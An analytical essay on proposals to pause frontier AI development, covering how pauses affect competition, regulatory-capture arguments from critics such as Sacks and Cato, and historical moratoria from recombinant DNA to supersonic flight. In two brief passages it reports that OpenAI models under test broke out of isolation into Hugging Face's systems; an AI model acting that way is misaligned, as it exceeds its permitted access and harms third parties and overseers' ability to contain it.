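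The effect of a freeze on the ranking depends on who has to stop. If one month of work brings every developer the same progress, then:

lead afterwards = lead before + leader's progress during the stop − follower's progress during the stop

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and the stop lasts six months.

| Who has to stop | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead afterwards |
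|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Everyone | 0 months | 0 months | 12 months |
| Anyone who has reached the leader's present level | 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Everyone, except for runs already under way, and only the leader has one | 6 months | 0 months | 18 months |

A cap at the leader's present level has the same effect over six months as stopping only the leader, but the effects differ if the stop lasts long enough. If only the leader stopped for 18 months, a follower that started a year behind would end up six months ahead. Under the cap, the follower would catch up after a year and then have to stop too. The 2023 letter proposed a cap of this kind at the level of GPT-4, which would probably have eroded OpenAI's lead, so Ng's charge that a pause is anti-competitive is a weak objection to the letter's proposal.

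An exemption for training runs already under way is the most favourable to the leading company, though it looks like an ordinary transitional rule. A company that has just started its largest run yet would have good reason to ask for one.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading labs. If the gap is four months, a six-month pause that bound only the leaders would leave them two months behind. This is the reasoning behind the view, described by Axios, that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A pause that binds only the leaders is therefore the most favourable to competition but also the most exposed to leakage, because the developers who catch up are outside it.

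A pause could make the leading companies' lead more valuable without making it longer. According to Schneier on Security, these companies have little time to earn back what they spend on a model because competitors soon release similar ones for free. A six-month pause on all developers would delay those free models by six months, and the leaders could keep charging for their best models in the meantime. But existing free models would remain available, which would limit how much the leaders could raise their prices.

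A pause could also protect the leading companies by bankrupting smaller rivals. Suppose a start-up has $60 million, spends $10 million a month, and has nothing to sell until it trains its next model. A six-month pause on all companies would bankrupt it, even though its models would fall no further behind. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend those months signing up customers and buying chips. Limiting the pause to training runs above the frontier would protect most start-ups, since few of them train at that scale. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models might even benefit from six months without changes to those models.

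In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' fears that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others are trying to catch up. By the arithmetic above, a slowdown confined to the largest companies would help the others catch up. The critics could still be right if the slowdown spread to the others or came with costly rules for everyone.

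Some opponents of a pause expect it to shrink the leading companies' lead. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) responds to a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that people defending computer systems need the best models, and that a pause would let attackers catch up. This assumes that a pause narrows the lead over those it does not bind. A critic who also says that a pause would lock in the leaders must mean their lead over law-abiding competitors, who would stop when told to. Both could happen under a national pause, with American start-ups staying behind while criminals and foreign developers closed in.

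The present ranking is also fairly recent. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years after ChatGPT, until early 2026, when insiders came close to agreeing that Anthropic had pulled ahead. It describes the contest between the two as too close to call. A pause would preserve a ranking that might otherwise have changed within months. But rivals who overtook a leader once could presumably do so again after the pause ended.

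### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In the classic account, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and have it designed for their benefit. A few companies can each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, whereas each member of the public loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile. Stigler thought one of the favours industries sought was control over the entry of rivals. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. That protection lasted about forty years, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

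Stigler's theory applies best to a permanent agency that decides case by case who may do what. A pause with a single limit for everyone and a fixed end date gives companies less to lobby for, though they can still lobby over the limit itself and the exemptions. Pacing gives them much more to lobby for because it requires continual decisions about speed. An open-ended pause is also vulnerable to industry influence if officials have to ask the leading developers when it is safe to resume.

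In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how some people can support a law on principle while others support it out of self-interest. Baptists and bootleggers both support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists make the moral case in public, and bootleggers gain customers because the legal shops are shut. The two groups never have to meet, and a politician can use the Baptists' arguments to justify a law that also pleases the bootleggers.

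In the debate over a pause, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and companies that want fewer rivals would be the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because one person can be both. An Anthropic employee may worry about AI and also own shares that would rise in value if competitors had to slow down.

Yandle's idea is more useful for predicting the form of a rule than for judging whether there should be one. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a good example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a strict-looking rule, and mining companies in the eastern United States kept a market for their high-sulphur coal. Sulphur pollution was a real problem,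 but the rule was a wasteful way to reduce it.

A company can also profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 article. Anthropic's proposals could work this way. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wants the rules to apply to all frontier companies and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of them. Parekh says Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit Amodei wants for AI that builds other AI. A law would add little to Anthropic's costs, while its rivals would have to start from nothing. But a sincerely worried company would also adopt such rules early.

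### Sacks, Zuckerberg and Cato

David Sacks has been the most prominent person to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and much of his case concerns a compute threshold. In an October 2026 post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he thought the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

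Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Amodei's latest appeal for legislation, arguing that well-funded labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

The arithmetic supports him if the duties are expensive and the same for everyone above the line. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, $20 million of compliance would cost more than the chips. He is probably also right about "eventually", since chip prices are falling. But his objection is to where the line is, and Congress could meet it by raising the line or exempting companies with low revenue and spending. A low line also has a safety rationale, because distillation can produce capable models with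 little computation. The EU's AI Act, which Anthropic did not write, also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

Sacks also questions the companies' sincerity. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports him asking why AI companies need the government's approval to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he wants them to do it without asking for anything in return. Although slowing down alone would be good evidence of sincerity, because it is expensive, refusing to do so is poor evidence of regulatory capture. A company that wanted a cartel would refuse to stop while its rivals continued, but so would a company that feared a catastrophe, because its rivals would build the dangerous model anyway. The companies' accompanying request for relief from antitrust law, which *How to Govern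 the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a "ruse", has added to the suspicion.

Sacks would rely on product liability rather than a system of approvals to discipline developers. Constantin points out that Europe's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability also affects large and small companies differently. Customers may prefer a supplier that can afford to pay damages, as websites may have preferred large vendors after the GDPR. But the threat of a $5 billion judgment restrains a start-up with $5 million in the bank less than it restrains Google, because the start-up has little to lose.

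Mark Zuckerberg also relies on liability and the market. According to Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026), he said in September that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so labs have a strong incentive to make their agents behave. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said each company must ensure that its own technology is safe. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he accepts that a company might pause over a safety concern, but he thinks the company should decide.

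This argument is stronger for harm to customers than for harm to anyone else. Someone whose AI agent deletes their files will switch to another company. But Hugging Face was not a customer in the test during which OpenAI's models broke into its systems, so it could not punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere. It could sue, but a lawsuit comes after the damage and is of little use if the damage is catastrophic.

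People on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg's position close to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells the chips those companies use. Meta is trying to catch up with the leading developers, and a pause for all companies would keep it behind them. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he invests in start-ups.

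The Cato Institute's case depends less on any one company's motives. In September, Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better ways to deal with the risks than shutting down innovation. A Cato podcast with the economist John Cochrane raised the question of whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without protecting the largest existing companies. In 2025, Huddleston told a congressional subcommittee that the AI industry was still in its infancy and that antitrust action against it would be misguided. Cato therefore opposes government intervention whether it would help the leading companies or break them up. This position is consistent, but it depends on the market staying open to newcomers on its own.

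In Cato's view, open-source developers do much to keep the AI market open. Huddleston (2026), in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, warned in November that policies blocking competitive open-source models in the United States would damage the whole American industry's position in the world. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run it. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back, so it could not meet a duty to monitor or recall dangerous models. An exemption for small companies would not solve this problem. A temporary limit on large training runs would not affect smaller open-weight models, but a licensing system designed around companies that keep their models on their own servers could exclude open-weight developers entirely.

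### Whether the market would be open without a pause

Computing costs already keep most companies away from the frontier. At the rental prices used above, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion for chips alone. Compared with that, $20 million in compliance costs would not be what stopped a newcomer. Second Thoughts counts only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as defining the course of AI, and adding Google would make three.

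The barrier is much lower just behind the frontier. A run of 10^26 operations costs a tenth as much, and followers can copy methods that the leaders spent years finding. Competition in AI comes largely from these companies, which sell something nearly as good for much less. A rule that covered them could therefore do real damage to competition, even if it didn't change who can afford the largest runs. A rule confined to the frontier would affect them only when they tried to cross its threshold. Its effect would then depend heavily on whether the restrictions applied in full at the threshold or phased in gradually, and whether the pause had an end date.

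Dave Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and says this matters even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Karpf objects to letting the leading companies police themselves, but thinks the worst arrangement available is a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors. It is hard to see why companies that cannot be trusted to propose rules should be trusted to operate without any.

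A proposal can be right even if it benefits its proposer. Smoke alarm makers profit from laws that require alarms, and the alarms still save lives. Anthropic stands to benefit from a slowdown, which is a reason to check the details of its plans, particularly where the threshold is set, how runs already under way are treated and who decides when to resume. Sacks's charge would be much harder to sustain against a pause that covered runs of 10^27 operations or more, made no exception for a leading company's unfinished run and ended on a date that no developer could change.

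## What regulation and moratoria did to earlier technologies

Ng called a government pause "a terrible precedent" and "awful innovation policy". He was predicting what happens after a government restrains a technology, and past restraints give some evidence on both points. Economists have measured how several permanent rules affected innovation, and scientists or governments have stopped a line of work altogether a few times.

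### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

The best general case against restricting technology in advance is probably Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may try new technologies and business models by default, that society deals with harms as they appear, and that anyone who wants a restriction beforehand has to justify it. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, says this freedom underlies the economic growth the internet brought, according to Hebrew University's *Permissionless Innovation* (2018).

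Thierer argues that people have to learn about a new technology by trial and error, because nobody can tell in advance which uses will succeed or which fears will prove justified. A rule against trying also prevents that learning. He adds that people usually adapt to new technologies, often in ways no official would have thought of, and that delaying an invention harms people when it would have reduced an existing danger. He concludes that a government that plans for every worst case will never get the best outcomes.

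The opposing idea is the precautionary principle, which has a strong and a weak form. Thierer describes the strong form, in which developers may not proceed until they prove that their invention will do no harm. Hardly anything could pass that test. The test also undermines itself, because a ban can cause harm too, and its supporters would have to prove that it won't. The weak form appears in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 2023 letter came close to the strong form when it called for confidence that a system's effects would be positive.

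Thierer accepts the weak form for some cases. He says precaution can make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas as examples. An AI catastrophe would be tangible and irreversible by definition, but people disagree about how probable it is and how soon it could come.

The high probability requirement seems to be the weakest part of Thierer's test. People would refuse to board an airliner with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing, even though a crash would not be "highly probable". The immediacy requirement also fits AI poorly because developers improve it in large steps, so the dangerous model already exists by the time the danger is immediate.

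Thierer applied his principle to the 2023 letter in R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, which he wrote with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole. They argue that laws on civil rights, consumer protection and defective products already cover AI, and that courts and agencies can develop new tools as actual problems arise. They add that a pause could delay systems that detect strokes and cancers early. To support the case for trial and error, Reason lists failed prophecies, including the prediction that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.

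Trial and error works well when people can see an error, trace its cause and recover from it. Most software errors meet these conditions. The disagreement over a pause is largely about whether the worst errors of frontier AI would meet them too.

### What permanent rules did to drugs, apps and French companies

In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe, before selling it. It also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over tests on people and removed the time limit on the agency's decisions. Seidman mentions in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 review of the debate about the law, that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to get one drug approved in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

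Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new chemical entities that companies introduced each year, meaning drugs that contain a single compound never sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951 to 1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall the 1962 law caused, Peltzman built a model from the years up to 1962. In the model, the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on how much medicine people buy, and each year they close about two-thirds of the gap between that number and the number they already have. The model matched the earlier rises and falls well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

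Peltzman used prices and market shares to estimate that the drugs the law kept off the market would have been worth $300–400 million a year to patients. Weaker price competition cost patients about another $50 million. They also wasted less money on ineffective drugs, but this saved at most $100–150 million a year and probably less than half that. By these estimates, the law's net effect was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

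The calculation depends on doctors and patients finding out within a few years whether a drug works. Peltzman found that sales of new drugs held up over time and took this as a sign that the drugs were good. But Seidman points out that doctors choose drugs without paying for them or taking them, rely heavily on the manufacturer for information, and cannot learn much about a drug's effects from their own patients without large controlled experiments. If so, a useless drug could keep selling for years.

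One of Peltzman's own checks suggests that the law did some good. Experts at the American Medical Association had reviewed 80 of the new drugs from 1960–62, and 16 of them (20%) looked ineffective, unproven or no better value than an alternative. Of 94 drugs from 1964–70, 9 (just under 10%) did. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance.

The size of the fall in new drugs is better supported. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If American introductions would have followed the British trend without the law, the law reduced them by 54%, slightly less than the 61% fall in the raw count.

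The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, pushed websites towards larger vendors for a time and may also have reduced the number of new apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

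The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage. The larger loss came from apps that developers never launched. Before the law, about 200,000 new apps arrived each quarter, and roughly 5% of them, or 10,000, reached 100,000 installations within a year. After the law, the number of successful new apps fell almost as steeply as the total, which suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed. Otherwise they would have given up mainly on the failures, and nearly all of those 10,000 would still have appeared. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law cuts the value people get from apps by 32%. This fits Thierer's argument well, since nobody can list the good apps that were never launched.

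Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that the study mostly measured Google's removal of low-quality apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards. In late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, the Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, while Apple's store never lost apps on a similar scale. Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of those from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues take this as evidence that the law had effects worldwide, but a clean-up by Google would have produced the same pattern.

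The finding about new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. But the decline began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app stores may have been filling up.

French labour law allows a cleaner comparison because companies take on new duties when they reach 50 employees, such as funding a works council and forming a health and safety committee. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to patent anything. They also found that companies normally patent more when demand rises in their export markets. Those just under the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought them under the new rules.

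Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimate relies mainly on companies further from the 50-employee threshold, so it is less affected by any companies that may under-report their staff to stay below it. The rules deterred only small improvements, because a company that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to aim for a breakthrough that would justify the extra costs.

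Permanent duties that began at a compute threshold might affect AI developers in a similar way. Some would keep their training runs just below the threshold, and those that crossed it would go well beyond it. The rule would then discourage modest models more than the largest models, the ones that worry supporters of a pause.

### What the studies leave out

All three studies measure the benefits people lost much better than the harms they avoided. Congress passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the older law, but doctors could still give it to patients as an experimental drug. Seidman reports that about 20,000 American patients received it and that ten of them gave birth to deformed babies. Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study. Seidman considers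 that study highly speculative because nobody knows how many such disasters would have occurred with or without the law.

As a rough calculation, a 5–10% tax on $5 billion comes to $250–500 million a year. If a drug disaster did $10 billion worth of harm, the law would pay for itself by preventing one every 20 to 40 years. Peltzman had eight years of data from after the law, too few to show whether it prevented disasters at that rate.

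Regulation can also cause deaths that are rarely attributed to it in the statistics, as when a patient dies while a good drug is still in testing. It is even harder to measure what a pause on AI would prevent or delay, because the feared disaster has never happened and the next model's benefits don't exist yet.

In their app study, Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on privacy, which the law was meant to protect, but they did find that apps became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend. Aghion and colleagues say that they did not count benefits to employees, such as better insurance and more say in how the company is run.

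All three studies also examine rules with no end date. Such rules lower the return on every future product, so some products never appear, whereas a stop with a known end mostly delays them. The evidence therefore supports Ng's complaint about innovation policy more strongly as applied to a permanent approval system for AI than to a six-month pause.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee wanted scientists to wait until they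 had assessed the dangers better or found ways to stop the bacteria from spreading. It could not enforce the pause, but there is no well-known case of a biologist breaking it.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. Some experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene. Others needed sealed rooms, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

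The voluntary halt stopped work in a small number of laboratories for about seven months. The guidelines that followed probably held up more. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a laboratory secure enough to meet the rules. The attempt failed. Genentech, a new company that was using synthetic DNA and so faced lighter restrictions, got bacteria to make human insulin that year, and the FDA approved the product in 1982. The restrictions may have helped Genentech succeed first, but they do not seem to have delayed insulin for long.

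The delay also gave scientists time to test their fears. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The results, published in 1979, suggested that the virus was much less dangerous in this form than on its own. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in steps over the following years. In hindsight, the pause probably prevented little direct harm. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter, though nobody had done those experiments when he signed it.

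### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Some virologists make a virus more infectious or deadly to learn how it might evolve. Critics worry that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. In 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

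Under the announcement, the pause would last until the government had completed a review and adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. Advisers held public meetings, and a contractor wrote a risk-benefit analysis of more than a thousand pages. In December 2017 the NIH resumed funding under a new system in which a panel reviews the riskiest proposals before they receive money.

Francis Collins, then NIH director, said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had later made exceptions for ten of them. Half of the exceptions were for work on MERS, because scientists badly needed laboratory animals that could catch the disease. The pause therefore burdened a small field, and officials could reduce that burden case by case.

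The pause's benefits are difficult to judge. The new review panel went on to examine only a few projects, and the pause did not apply to research funded privately or from abroad. Whether it covered an experiment depended on what officials expected the experiment to do. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover a project altering bat coronaviruses, carried out partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A pause on AI models "expected" to be dangerous would require officials to make the same kind of judgement, relying mostly on information from the developer.

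### Supersonic flight over land, from 1973

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a loud boom on the ground along its whole route. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by producing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The rule had no end date and set no conditions for lifting the ban.

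The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land stayed in force for more than half a century. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it within 180 days and replace it with limits on noise. The start-up Boom Supersonic had already flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. NASA flew its own quiet design for the first time that October.

Passengers lost some time because of the ban on supersonic flight over land, but millions of people were spared regular sonic booms. At cruising speed, an airliner covers the roughly 4,000 kilometres between New York and Los Angeles in about four and a half hours, and an aircraft flying twice as fast would save a little over two. The ban was not the only reason passengers had no such aircraft. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, burned a great deal of fuel and carried only about 100 people,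 and just 14 entered airline service even though the ban did not affect flights over the ocean.

The wording of the FAA's rule probably did more damage than the decision to regulate. The rule limited speed, although the public's complaint was about noise. Even a quiet aircraft could not have flown across the country at supersonic speed, so companies had little reason to develop one. In 2016 Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond of the Mercatus Center proposed a noise limit instead, which would have rewarded quieter designs.

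Compute thresholds have a similar flaw, because they limit computation rather than danger. If a threshold stayed in place for years, a developer that found a safer way to train a large model would gain nothing from the discovery. The developer would benefit under a limit based on capability tests. The difference would hardly matter over a few months.

### Whether temporary stops become permanent

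Ng's remark about precedent reflects a fear that a temporary pause would be extended or made permanent. *No to the AI Pause* (2023), a newsletter essay, warns that the precautionary principle implicit in a temporary pause will "one day push for a permanent pause". A reader commented on the essay that six months could easily become a year, like the pause on American student loan repayments. The government introduced that pause in March 2020 for a few months and extended it repeatedly until the autumn of 2023. The 2023 letter gives this fear some support, since it asked for a pause of "at least" six months.

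| What stopped | Who imposed it | Condition for ending | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists, then the NIH through its grants | Better knowledge of the dangers, or ways to contain them | 7 months; 23 months until federal guidelines |
| Funding for gain-of-function research on three kinds of virus | The White House | Review completed and new policy adopted | 38 months |
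| Civil supersonic flight over US land | The FAA | None | 52 years until the order to repeal |

Neither biology pause became permanent. The supersonic ban lasted, but the FAA had never presented it as temporary. These cases therefore do not show that temporary stops become permanent, though three well-known examples are too few to rule it out.

These cases suggest that a stated condition for ending a pause helps, but is not enough by itself. In 1975 the American government decided to fund research on in vitro fertilisation only with the approval of an ethics board. A board was working by 1978 and reported in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but the government let it lapse in 1980 and never replaced it. Nobody else could give approval, so the funding freeze lasted until Congress abolished the requirement in 1993. Private clinics continued without federal money. An AI pause that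 ended only when a particular agency certified that it was safe to resume could get stuck in the same way, especially if the agency had as much trouble keeping its staff as the American testing centre did in 2026.

A fixed end date avoids that problem, but people can extend it. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The halt lasted a year, though no government required them to extend it. They had promised to explain their work to the public and give governments time to review their rules, and this took longer than they had expected.

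Whether a ban or pause continues by default seems to matter more than who imposes it. The FAA's ban continued automatically, so anyone who wanted to end it had to persuade the agency to write a new rule. If a pause expires unless a legislature renews it, its supporters have to persuade legislators to keep it.

It also matters whether anyone is left to argue for resuming. The biologists who paused in 1974 said they wanted to get back to work. After 1973 no American company was building supersonic airliners, so there was hardly any industry to lobby against the ban until start-ups such as Boom appeared some forty years later. A pause on training new frontier models would leave the AI companies in business, with revenue from their existing models and a strong interest in starting again. An indefinite extension against their wishes looks unlikely, though some might welcome an extension if the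 rules protected their lead.

Ng's remark can also mean that halting one technology makes governments more willing to halt others. There is some evidence of a direct effect within the same field. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which defined that research more broadly and was to last until officials had written a stricter policy. The second suspension was probably easier to order because officials could use the first as a model. But it also followed a pandemic that many Americans blamed on a laboratory, so there would have been pressure for it even without the first.

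The evidence that pausing one technology leads to pauses on others is weaker. Campaigners for new pauses often cite Asilomar, and the 2023 letter mentioned gain-of-function research and human cloning as areas where society had already held back. But citing these precedents did not bring about an AI pause. In the half-century after Berg's letter, the United States let the personal computer, the commercial internet and the smartphone develop with very little prior approval, and Thierer uses the internet as his main example of permissionless innovation.

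The pause on recombinant DNA did not lead to tighter laws on biology. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA, and none became law. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills and could cite the NIH guidelines as proof that someone was already managing the risk, so an early, limited pause may have helped prevent a harsher one.

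Permanent approval systems have lasted longer than any of these pauses. The 1962 drug law is still in force, despite decades of argument about its costs. In 1973, Peltzman was puzzled that the law faced so little political opposition when it seemed to harm the people it was meant to protect. A critic who fears lasting restrictions on AI probably has more reason to oppose a licensing agency than a moratorium that expires.

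### How far the biology cases apply to frontier AI

The 1974 pause is the favourite example of AI pause supporters, and it resembles their proposal in a few useful ways. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of the people who understood it knew one another. The scientists stopped particular experiments and let the rest of biology continue. They also had a research programme for the pause, which eventually produced evidence about how dangerous the experiments were.

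The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had much less to lose than AI developers do. The technology had no products or investors, and Genentech did not exist until 1976. A biologist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, but that risk was small because everyone else was waiting too. A frontier AI developer that stops has to keep paying for its chips while its customers look at what competitors offer.

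Containment is also harder to rely on with AI. Biologists could weaken a strain of bacteria, test whether it survived outside the laboratory, and expect its behavior to stay roughly the same. OpenAI thought it had isolated some models, but they broke into Hugging Face's systems. AI researchers have no standard test to show that a frontier model cannot escape containment, so they would find it harder to agree on when it was safe to resume development.

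The supersonic ban had an advantage that an AI pause would lack. Anyone who broke it did so in American airspace, where people on the ground could hear the boom, and supersonic flights in other countries did not harm Americans. But a model trained abroad can reach American users or computer systems within seconds of its release.

The American government also controlled both biology pauses largely through research funding. The NIH could set conditions for its grants without a new law, make exceptions quickly and resume funding when it was satisfied. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so withholding research grants would not stop them. To order a pause, the government would need a law that covers private companies, and Congress would have to decide when that law expires.

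## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

Halting biology experiments set a few laboratories back by months or years, and permanent rules on drugs and apps deprived people of products that were never launched. A pause on frontier AI would also have drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce that likelihood. Ng thought the danger was remote, so he had little need to weigh it against the drawbacks of a pause.

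### A break-even condition

As an illustration, a pause is worth having if:

(1 − λ) × q × Δ × L > d × B + C

The left side is the harm that the pause prevents on average, and the right side is what it costs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Leakage, the share of the benefit lost because development continues elsewhere | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that people use the time well | 0.5 |
| Δ | Cut in the probability of catastrophe if they do | 0.001 or 0.002 |
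| L | Loss in a catastrophe | 1,000 |
| d | Length of the pause in years | 0.5 |
| B | Benefit forgone per year | 1 |
| C | Cost of enforcement | 0.1 |

The unit is one year's benefit from the AI that the pause holds back, so a catastrophe here does a thousand times as much harm as a year's delay. The right side comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6. If a well-used pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand, the left side is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.35, and the pause fails the test. At two in a thousand, the left side is 0.70 and the pause passes, but nobody can measure the probability precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

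A government's ignorance lowers q. If officials had only a 10% chance of using the time well, the left side would drop to 0.14 at Δ = 0.002, and the pause would fail the test badly. But it would pass again, at 0.70, if a well-used pause cut the risk by a full percentage point. Incompetence and leakage both scale down the benefit of a pause, so a critic who relies on either also has to say how large the danger is.

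The condition leaves a lot out. It counts a badly run pause only as wasted time, although such a pause could do harm. It uses a single figure for L, but catastrophes range from a long blackout to human extinction. It leaves out the option of pausing later. It also counts only the benefits lost during the pause itself. If all future benefits arrived half a year late, would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, and were discounted at 4% a year, the loss would be about twice d × B.

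### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones studies how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year the AI runs also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone.

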